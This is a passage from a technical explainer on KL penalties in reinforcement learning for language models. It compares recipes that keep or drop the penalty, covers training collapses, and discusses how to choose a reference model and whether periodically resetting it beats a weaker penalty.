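Hu and colleagues compared versions of their recipe on a 7-billion-parameter model, with the KL estimate in the loss, in the reward and in neither. The version without KL had the highest average score on two mathematics tests and a set of difficult science questions, and its responses grew longest. In another comparison, on a Llama 3.1 chat model already trained on examples of long reasoning, training without a KL loss was again the most accurate and also the most stable. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give the values of β, so readers can't tell whether a weaker penalty would have closed the gap.

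Extra length isn't always useful, though Hu and colleagues count the longer responses as an advantage. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained models for machine translation without the KL penalty, and response length first dropped and later drifted upward, much as it does in mathematics. But most of the gain in translation quality came in the first 400 steps or so, before the responses had grown much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found a bias in GRPO that can make *incorrect* responses progressively longer, so if the penalty restrains some of that growth, it helps.

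Direct comparisons don't all favor dropping the penalty. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the usual KL loss raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on several tests and lowered the largest model's. The penalty often slows learning at moderate strengths, by an amount that depends on the model as well as on β.

### What a second model costs

A reference model takes up memory and has to process every response the policy generates. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter reference take up 64 gigabytes, most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. The reference doesn't need gradients and has to process each response only once, but its outputs can't be computed in advance because the policy generates the responses during training.

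A forward pass through the reference model adds little to training time. Computing gradients takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the extra pass lengthens an update by about a third, but generating the responses usually takes far longer than the update. At the speeds Ackermann and colleagues measured, a reference pass would add around 0.02 seconds to a step of about 7.5 seconds, well under 1%.

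*Magistral* calls the penalty's compute cost "unjustified", which makes sense if the penalty has no useful effect, as the team believed. But compute cost is a weak reason to drop a penalty that helps. Tuning another hyperparameter, which Hu and colleagues mention, may be the larger practical burden, because each trial value of β requires its own run, and those runs are expensive for a 32-billion-parameter model.

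### Runs that collapsed without a penalty

Liao and colleagues found that training collapsed without the KL penalty when they used GRPO on Qwen2-VL, a model that takes text, images and video as input, with 14 responses per question. With β = 0, the reward for following the required format broke down during training. With β = 0.0001 it didn't, and the 2-billion-parameter model trained with this value gained 12.1 points on a test of spatial reasoning. They suspect that something specific to spatial questions causes the instability.

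Even a coefficient this small can matter because the formula in the paper applies K3 to the whole response, where its gradient can be enormous. For a response 10 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, the gradient multiplier is about 22,000. If the software follows that formula, β = 0.0001 reduces the multiplier to 2.2, which still pushes the response's probability back up about as hard as a strong positive advantage. A tiny β can therefore have little effect near the reference but a large one when the policy has almost stopped producing something that the reference often produced.

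The evidence is thin, consisting of one pair of curves that show the format reward rather than accuracy. The team trained low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Adapters often need higher rates than full models, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 10⁻⁶ that other teams used, but a lower rate might also have prevented the collapse.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another collapse. In experiments on models trained from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each sequence, GRPO's error rose over training when β was 0, and setting β to 0.04 prevented this. These models had no pretrained version to serve as a reference, so the penalty measured divergence from π_old, the policy that had generated the current samples. The paper explains that the penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its data while training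 reused each batch several times. This result supports limiting how far the policy moves on each batch, which a recipe could do without a reference model.

A fixed reference seems more useful when the reward is unreliable. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trains a model without a checker, using the model's own confidence in its responses as the reward. A model can become more confident without becoming more correct. Moderate KL penalties gave the best accuracy, and the paper describes a trade-off between stability and performance as the penalty varies. Confidence is a much less reliable reward than a matching final answer, so this result fits the older view that the need for a penalty depends on how much one can trust the reward.

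### Base models and fine-tuned models

*Scaling Up RL* attributes the disagreement to differences in the starting model. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to base models with no supervised fine-tuning. A base model has to learn long reasoning from almost nothing, so keeping the trained model close to it is a poor goal. NVIDIA instead started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to write coherent chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. Departures from such a model are more likely to be harmful, so a reference is worth keeping.

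The argument is sensible, and it agrees with the theory, in which the penalty costs more when the reference rarely produces good responses. To support it, the NVIDIA team compared four ways of training:

- With plain GRPO and no penalty, the policy's entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low.
- A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the drop.
- Raising the upper clipping limit, a technique from DAPO, also slowed it.
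- So did an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy is too low.

The comparison reports entropy, not final accuracy. The team chose the penalty plus the higher clipping limit, a combination it considered more robust than the entropy bonus. But the experiment doesn't show that the penalty was still needed with the higher limit. The final model gained an average of 14.7 points in mathematics over its starting point, and more in logic puzzles. Those gains come from the whole recipe and about 16,000 GPU hours of training.

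Other results show that a fine-tuned starting point is not enough to make the penalty worthwhile. The Skywork team began from a larger model of the same family, trained on outputs from the same DeepSeek model, and found that the penalty held the model back. The Llama model in Hu and colleagues' second comparison had also received supervised training on long reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues used two chat models, and the penalty helped neither under a rule-based reward.

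The coefficient may explain more of the conflict between NVIDIA and Skywork than the starting model does. Skywork tested β = 0.001, ten times NVIDIA's value. In long runs, both teams saw the penalty grow more dominant until updates became less effective. Skywork solved this by removing the penalty, while NVIDIA kept the penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

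### Different strengths for different domains

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek, which had popularized GRPO with a KL term, was therefore making more limited use of the term.

The way DeepSeek trained the model makes this practical. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning. Reasoning and agent tasks had rule-based rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a reward model scored responses against each prompt's own rubric. A developer with a similar setup can give each kind of prompt its own β, even within one batch.

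The report doesn't identify which domains need a strong penalty and gives no coefficients or accuracy figures for this finding. Presumably general tasks need it most, because a reward model is easier to exploit than a check of the final answer. If so, the finding fits both Lambert's argument about automatic checks and Ouyang and colleagues' reason for using the penalty with learned reward models. It would also often be more useful to ask which tasks a model drops the penalty for than whether it drops the penalty at all, since one model may train with several strengths at once.

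The separate reward for keeping to one language also partly replaces the KL penalty. DeepSeek adds that sampling only from the more likely tokens, and applying the same restriction during training, helps keep the language consistent. A recipe with these tools loses less by setting β to zero in mathematics.

### What limits drift when β is zero

The recipes that trained well without a KL penalty (β = 0) still limited how fast the policy could change, by restricting the size of its updates, the number of updates, or both.

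| Recipe | Updates per batch | Learning rate | Allowed range of the clipped ratio | Other restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 to 1.2, with no effect on a single update | None |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 7B baseline | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | No effect on a single update | None |
| *DAPO* | 16 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 to 1.4 | KL penalty with β = 0.0001 |

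When training takes several steps on one batch, clipping slows the policy's drift from the reference model but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes. Suppose a useful token has a probability of 0.01. If clipping held each ratio of new to old probability exactly to 1.2, raising that token's probability to 0.5 would take at least 22 batches, or 16 with DAPO's limit of 1.28. DAPO raised the limit after entropy fell quickly in its early runs, because the standard value slowed the growth of rare tokens without restricting common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can go to 0.999 without reaching the limit.

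**Small learning rates.** AdamW, the usual optimizer for these models, rescales the gradient so that one step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. Hu and colleagues trained their largest model for 1,100 steps at 10⁻⁶ and then for 100 more at a falling rate, so a typical weight could move by about 0.001 at most. Changes this small can still alter a model's behavior a great deal, since billions of weights can move together, but they rule out sudden jumps. Each update also averaged over 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 questions, which reduces the random part of the drift.

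**Groups with identical rewards.** In GRPO, a question produces no reward gradient if all its sampled responses earn the same reward. With 16 responses per question, a policy that is right 95% of the time gets all 16 correct in 44% of groups, and a policy that is right 99% of the time does so in 85%. Without a penalty, training on questions that the policy has mastered therefore slows down by itself. A KL term in the loss keeps acting on these groups, with no reward gradient to oppose it. This may be one reason why the penalty tends to outweigh the reward late in training. *Magistral* discards such groups, and DAPO replaces them with harder or easier questions until the batch is full, which speeds up learning but removes some of the natural slowdown.

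Drift from the reference model accumulates, so a recipe that is stable for 1,000 steps may fail later. Shah and colleagues' stable runs without a penalty lasted at most 350 steps. NVIDIA designed its recipe for much longer training, and even with the penalty its first run eventually lost accuracy on programming problems. The Skywork baseline trained for 2,700 steps with no penalty and no entropy bonus, and reached 69.2% on AIME 2024. This is good evidence that longer runs don't always need a penalty, though training started from a model that could already reason.

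The Skywork experiments suggest that fresh samples from the current policy matter most. The team compared one, two and four updates on each batch of 64 questions. With two or four, entropy fell to very low values within a few training steps, and test accuracy stopped improving consistently. With one, entropy declined gradually, and accuracy rose more slowly at first but kept rising and overtook the other runs.

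Splitting a batch into parts also makes each update noisier, so the team checked whether the smaller parts caused the collapse. Entropy did not collapse when it ran single updates on batches of 32 and 16 questions. It did collapse with four updates on a batch of 256, where each part was as large as the baseline's whole batch. The old samples were therefore the more likely cause. Hu and colleagues also found that a single update per batch gave higher rewards than several.

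Taking only one update from each batch requires more responses per update, and generating responses is the slowest part of training. DAPO takes 16 updates from 8,192 responses, while Hu and colleagues take one from the same number. A team that drops the penalty to save compute may therefore need much more compute for generation to keep training stable.

The Skywork team also tried replacing the KL penalty's restraint with an entropy bonus. In a test that continued from one of its partly trained models, fixed coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.01 all eventually made entropy rise sharply until the model broke down. Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus has no reference term that penalizes gibberish.

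The team adjusted the coefficient during training. It starts at zero, rises by 0.005 at each step when entropy is below a target of 0.2, and falls by the same amount when entropy is above the target. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. This kept entropy from collapsing in a model that took two updates per batch, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily across the three training stages.

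Large asynchronous systems can't rely on fresh samples, and Shah and colleagues found that training in this setting was unstable without a small KL penalty.

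## Choosing and updating the reference model

A developer who uses a KL penalty has to choose a reference model. The usual candidates are the pretrained base model, the supervised fine-tuned model and a checkpoint from an earlier stage of reinforcement learning.

The optimal policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted toward high-reward responses, so the choice of reference determines how strongly the penalty discourages each behavior. Suppose a checker accepts only answers in a certain format. If the base model uses the format once in 1,000 responses, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the base model. If the supervised model uses it 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.1 nats. But supervised training can also increase the penalty on a behavior. If a solution method makes up 5% of the base model's attempts and 0.1% of the supervised model's,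 a policy that always uses it is at least 3.0 nats from the base model and 6.9 from the supervised one.

The supervised model is the natural reference when its training examples show behavior worth keeping, as in summarization or chat. A base model as the reference allows more unusual methods but also more bad writing, and many teams that start training from a base model drop the KL penalty altogether.

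When training runs in stages, the checkpoint from the previous stage becomes an attractive reference model. The Skywork team began its second stage from a policy that had already drifted from the original model but kept the original as the reference, and the penalty pulled the policy most of the way back. If the team had used the first-stage checkpoint as the reference, the penalty's gradient would have been zero at the start of the second stage. The penalty would then have preserved whatever the policy learned in the first stage, including any tendency to cut solutions short.

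### A reference with too little spread

A reference can also do harm by being too narrow. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated robots. Their reference was a neural network that had learned to imitate a few expert demonstrations. In each state it outputs a normal distribution over actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the policy outputs another with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The divergence between them is

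KL(π‖π_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the policy's standard deviation σ is 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference's by 0.2. Reducing the reference's variance σ₀² from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the divergence from 2.0 to 23.3 nats and the gradient with respect to the policy's mean, (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², from 20 to 200. Both the divergence and the gradient grow without limit as σ₀² approaches zero.

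Such small variances arise in practice. Supervised training fits the reference network to the states in the demonstrations but doesn't constrain its predictions elsewhere. In those other states, the variance shrank toward zero, so the penalty was strongest where the mean was also unreliable.

Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference's variance by fixing its means so that it achieved 60% of the best possible score and setting the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL divergence and the gradients exploded, and the policy's score collapsed or improved less. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

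Setting a minimum variance for the reference model didn't solve the problem in a door-opening task. Every neural-network reference had a minimum of about 0.01, but the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. A minimum variance keeps the gradient finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward bad actions in unfamiliar states. Taking the variance from several networks combined didn't solve the problem either.

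The reference that worked was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain the further a state is from its data. All the references in the door test had the same means, which alone solved the task about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The method takes longer to run as the amount of data grows. On another task, an epoch with 15,000 data points took 47 seconds instead of 12.

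A Gaussian process isn't a practical reference for a language model, but token probabilities can be sharpened in the same way. Dividing a normal distribution's variance by ten is equivalent to raising its density to the tenth power and renormalizing. If a reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the same operation reduces the probability of "no" to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A policy that picks each word half the time has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the original reference and 10.3 nats from the sharpened one.

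Pretraining covers far more situations than 25 robot demonstrations, so a base or supervised language model is less likely to be confidently wrong in this way. The risk seems greatest when the reference is a reinforcement learning checkpoint that has lost most of its entropy. A developer could flatten such a reference by dividing its logits by a temperature above 1. Ziegler and colleagues did the opposite, sharpening their reference with a temperature of 0.7.

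### Replacing the reference during a run

In *Scaling Up RL*, the NVIDIA team replaced the reference several times within one long training effort:

1. Train with the KL penalty and watch the scores on a set of validation questions.
2. When the scores fall sharply or stop improving, copy the current policy's weights into the reference.
3. Clear the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that AdamW uses to scale each update.
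4. Continue training, with changes to the data or settings if needed.

The team resets the reference because the KL term may come to dominate the loss as training continues, making updates less effective. Clearing the optimizer state makes sense because its averages still include the pull toward the old reference, which the reset removes.

The first of the eight runs ended with unstable training and a sharp drop in scores on programming problems. The scores recovered after the team reset the reference model and cleared the optimizer, keeping the rest of the setup the same. This is the clearest evidence from the project that a reset helps, though it's unclear how much of the recovery came from the new reference and how much from the cleared optimizer. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as sampling 32 responses per question instead of 16.

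A penalty with β = 0.0001 could still dominate the reward because NVIDIA used K3 in the loss, where a single token can produce a very large gradient. If the penalty were in the reward, a correct answer would offset 10,000 nats of divergence. In the loss, if the policy samples a token whose probability it has lowered from 0.5 to one in a million, the penalty multiplies ∇log π by about −50, while the reward usually multiplies it by around 1. Such samples are rare, but a batch of 256 questions with 16 responses each contains millions of tokens.

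A reset makes every ratio equal to 1, which immediately removes these spikes. This is consistent with the team's advice to reset after KL spikes, although the team doesn't give this explanation.

### What repeated resets add up to

If each round of training reaches its optimum, a series of resets follows the same path as mirror descent, with 1/β as the step size. As Ackermann and colleagues derive, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and normalizes them, so after k rounds the policy is

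π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β).

This is the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k and the original reference, where k is the number of rounds, one more than the number of resets.

In the two-answer example, where the original reference is right 10% of the time, a fixed reference at β = 1 stops the policy at an accuracy of 0.23. Resets take it much further:

| Rounds at β = 1 | Equivalent β in a single run | Accuracy | KL from the current reference, in nats | KL from the original reference, in nats |
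|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |

The policy ends each round within 0.12 nats of its current reference. The four end-of-round distances add up to only 0.38 nats, yet the policy finishes 1.58 nats from where it began.

In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) measured how far real training rounds fall short of their optimum. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on two small planning tasks, choosing the next of 8 safety tests or the next of 12 steps in a physics problem, and refreshed the reference model between rounds. With so few options, they could estimate the policy's probabilities directly by sampling 4,096 choices from each starting point. With a starting KL coefficient of 0.375, eight rounds that each reached their optimum should match a single run with a coefficient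 of 0.047.

The measured policies had moved as if the coefficient were about three times larger, with fitted factors of 3.04 for the safety tests and 3.45 for the physics steps. Eight real rounds therefore changed the policy about as much as two and a half ideal ones. Once Song and Zhu had fitted the scale, the formula still predicted fairly well which choices became more likely, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 between the predicted and measured changes in probability. The tasks are tiny, so the factor of three may not transfer to other recipes.

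The β/k rule also depends on the direction of the KL. Recipes that follow GRPO put K3 in the loss, which penalizes the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). In the two-answer example, four rounds at β = 1 reach an accuracy of 0.87, while one run at β = 0.25 reaches 0.78. Eight rounds at β = 1 reach 0.99, while one run at β = 0.125 reaches 0.89. Under the forward KL, resetting the reference therefore leads to a different policy than weakening the penalty does, even with exact training.

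### The interval between resets

Keeping the same reference model throughout training gives the ordinary KL penalty. Replacing the reference with the current model after every batch turns the penalty into a limit on how far the model moves per batch, which has no effect if training takes only one gradient step per batch.

Between these extremes, β and the reset interval together limit how fast the policy can change. In the two-answer example, the penalty balances the reward when the policy's log-odds for the correct answer are 1/β above the reference's. At β = 1 and a reset every 200 steps, the log-odds can rise by at most 1 per 200 steps. At β = 0.1 the limit would be 10, which few runs would reach in 200 steps, so the penalty would have little effect. Runs with resets therefore usually use a larger β. For their smallest Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tried β values from 0.2 to 0.4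 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) refresh the reference model at fixed intervals. To shorten reasoning, they multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer earns 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.61 after 500. If 100-token attempts are right 60% of the time and 500-token attempts 85%, the shorter ones earn more on average. The team warns that a policy that changes too fast under such a reward can collapse, stopping early and losing its ability to reason.

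To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues copy the policy into the reference every u steps, which keeps updates small "like a trust region". They chose u and β to maximize accuracy without discounting, then used the same values for the discounted runs. On school mathematics problems, discounting shortened the average response of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH problems, responses fell from 491 tokens to 385 and accuracy from 64.80% to 64.55%. Discounting can evidently work alongside a moving reference. It is less clear whether the moving reference prevented a collapse, because they didn't compare runs with and without updating the reference.

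#### Slow moving averages

Instead of replacing the reference all at once, training software can move it a little at every step:

reference weights ← (1 − α) · reference weights + α · policy weights.

The reference then follows the policy with a delay of roughly 1/α steps. If averaging the weights had the same effect as averaging the log-odds, the correct answer's log-odds would rise by about α/β per step. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, this matches the pace of a hard reset every 100 steps. Averaging changes the loss gradually, whereas a hard reset removes the whole penalty in one step. With either method, the policy can drift arbitrarily far from the original model if training lasts long enough.

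Elastic Reset, proposed by Noukhovitch and colleagues in 2023, also uses an average, but to reset the policy. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method averages the policy's weights during training. Every R steps, it replaces the policy with the average and restarts the average from the initial model. Unlike a reference reset, which moves the reference forward, this moves the policy partway back toward the initial model.

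#### Trust Region DPO

The reference also matters in training that never samples from the policy. For two responses, the formula for the optimal policy rearranges to

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · ( log[π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − log[π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] ).

The reward differences between responses can thus be computed from the optimal policy's log-ratios. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) uses this to train the policy without a separate reward model. It fits the scaled differences in log-ratios to human comparisons, as one would fit the differences in a reward model's scores, and the fitted network is the policy itself.

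Trust Region DPO, by Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), copies the policy into the reference after every R updates. This is meant to counter a side effect of DPO, which often lowers the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this can't be why resetting the reference helps GRPO, which trains on the policy's own samples and doesn't have the problem.

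### Do resets beat a weaker penalty?

If resets only loosened the penalty, a smaller β would work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarization task, using a large reward model in place of human raters, much as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained a proxy reward model on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labeled by the large model. They then optimized policies against the proxy and used the large model to judge how often each policy's summaries beat the reference summaries. In the runs with resets, they reset the reference model every 200 steps.

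| Policy | Supervised model | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added between 8 and 16 points for three of the four models. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one with a fixed reference, even though the team had tuned β for both. Resets made no difference for the larger Qwen model, whose policy with a fixed reference already had the highest win rate in the table, so there may have been little left to gain. Resets barely changed DPO's results.

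The team then looked for a coefficient that would match the resets while keeping the original reference. For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β matched them. At the same distance from the original model, the runs with resets had higher true scores. The team also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i. By the derivation above, this schedule should give each round the same optimum as with resets. It did clearly better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets.

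A more direct experiment compared a run with β = 0.3 and resets to one with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference, which should be equivalent after five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the proxy scores were roughly similar, but the true score was considerably higher with resets, so the policy with resets had evidently exploited the proxy less.

One weakness is that these runs had the KL penalty in the loss, as GRPO does. This targets the forward KL, under which a weaker coefficient and a series of resets have different optima. That mismatch could account for some of the difference, though it doesn't obviously explain a higher true score at a similar proxy score.

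#### The flat-optimum explanation

For summarization, Ackermann and colleagues reject NVIDIA's explanation that the KL term's dominance is the problem, because a smaller or decreasing β would then have been enough. They argue instead that resets steer training toward flat regions of the proxy reward, where small changes to the policy hardly change its score.

The team followed one Pythia run closely. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank. Sharpness, the largest drop in proxy reward over 32 random changes to the weights, also fell, as did the proxy's error in predicting the large model's preferences between the policy's current summaries. The next round therefore began with a proxy that was more accurate on the text the policy was writing. The team attributes this to gradient descent's known tendency to drift toward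 flat regions late in training, which makes a long interval between resets important. Longer intervals gave a better true score for a given distance from the original model, but 400 steps per round took too much compute.

Their theory links sharpness to error through pairs of similar responses. Suppose two responses are so alike that their true rewards can differ by at most D, but the proxy's scores for them differ by more than K, with K larger than D. Then the proxy must be wrong about the pair. If a share P of the policy's pairs are like this, the proxy's average prediction loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

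2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P,

where σ is the logistic function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. With K = 2, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013 nats. A proxy that always called the pair a toss-up would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

The guaranteed effect is small. The same theory underlies gradient regularization, and it has the same two limitations here. The proxy can be wrong even in a flat region, and the proof assumes that responses vary continuously.

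The measurements have other possible explanations too. At the optimum of any penalized round the policy gradient is zero, so the gradient should shrink late in a round whether or not the region is flat. The KL term also keeps acting after the reward levels off, and that might by itself move the policy toward more ordinary summaries, which the proxy scores better. The team gives a similar explanation for why the schedule fell short, saying that after a reset the penalty holds the policy near the good region the previous round found, while a weaker pull toward the original model doesn't.

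On the AlpacaFarm chat instructions, resets had no consistent advantage. They beat the fixed reference only for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy (17.4% against 16.9%), and lost at 3 billion parameters (49.2% against 52.8%). In three repeats of the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters, resets won once, by 4 points, with the most accurate reward model, and lost twice, by 3 points and by half a point. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and stopped early, so the policies may have gone through too few rounds to benefit.

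### What a reset gives up

With a fixed reference model, the KL coefficient limits how far the policy can move in total before further movement adds more penalty than reward. Each time the reference is reset to the current policy, the penalty returns to zero and the policy can move further, but any fault it has learned by then becomes part of the reference.

In the earlier case, a model can change only how often it mixes languages, and mixed-language solutions are 10 points more accurate. With a fixed reference at β = 0.1, the share of mixed solutions rises from 1% to 2.7% and stops. With resets, the odds of mixing grow by the same factor in every round, so the share reaches 2.7%, 7%, 17%, 36% and 60% over five rounds. If the team then changes the reward to discourage mixing, the KL penalty slows the correction, because the reference now mixes languages too.

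Resetting the reference makes lost variety permanent in the same way. If one correct answer starts out 9 times as likely as another and training raises that ratio to 73, a penalty toward the original reference still pulls the ratio back toward 9. After the reference is reset to the current model, the penalty pulls the ratio toward 73 instead.

Resets also weaken the protection against random drift. In the earlier example of a choice between two equivalent outputs, the fixed reference kept the typical displacement of the log-odds at about 0.7. With a reset every 200 steps, the displacements from successive rounds add up, and the typical value after 2,000 steps is about 2.2, compared with 4.5 without any penalty.

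With a learned reward model, each reset also moves the reference toward text that labelers never compared. The summarization results suggest that a good reward model can tolerate several resets, but the reward model in those experiments was trained on far more data than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to beat chance.

A team can at least track the drift by keeping the original model and periodically measuring the KL from it. The KL from the current reference doesn't show the total drift because it returns to zero at each reset.

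The team can also keep a weak penalty toward the original model alongside a stronger one toward the latest copy. The stronger penalty limits how fast the policy changes, and the weaker one determines where it ends up. In the two-answer example, a coefficient of 0.25 toward the original model makes accuracy level off at 0.86, no matter how many times the copy is reset. Using both penalties requires memory for a second frozen model.
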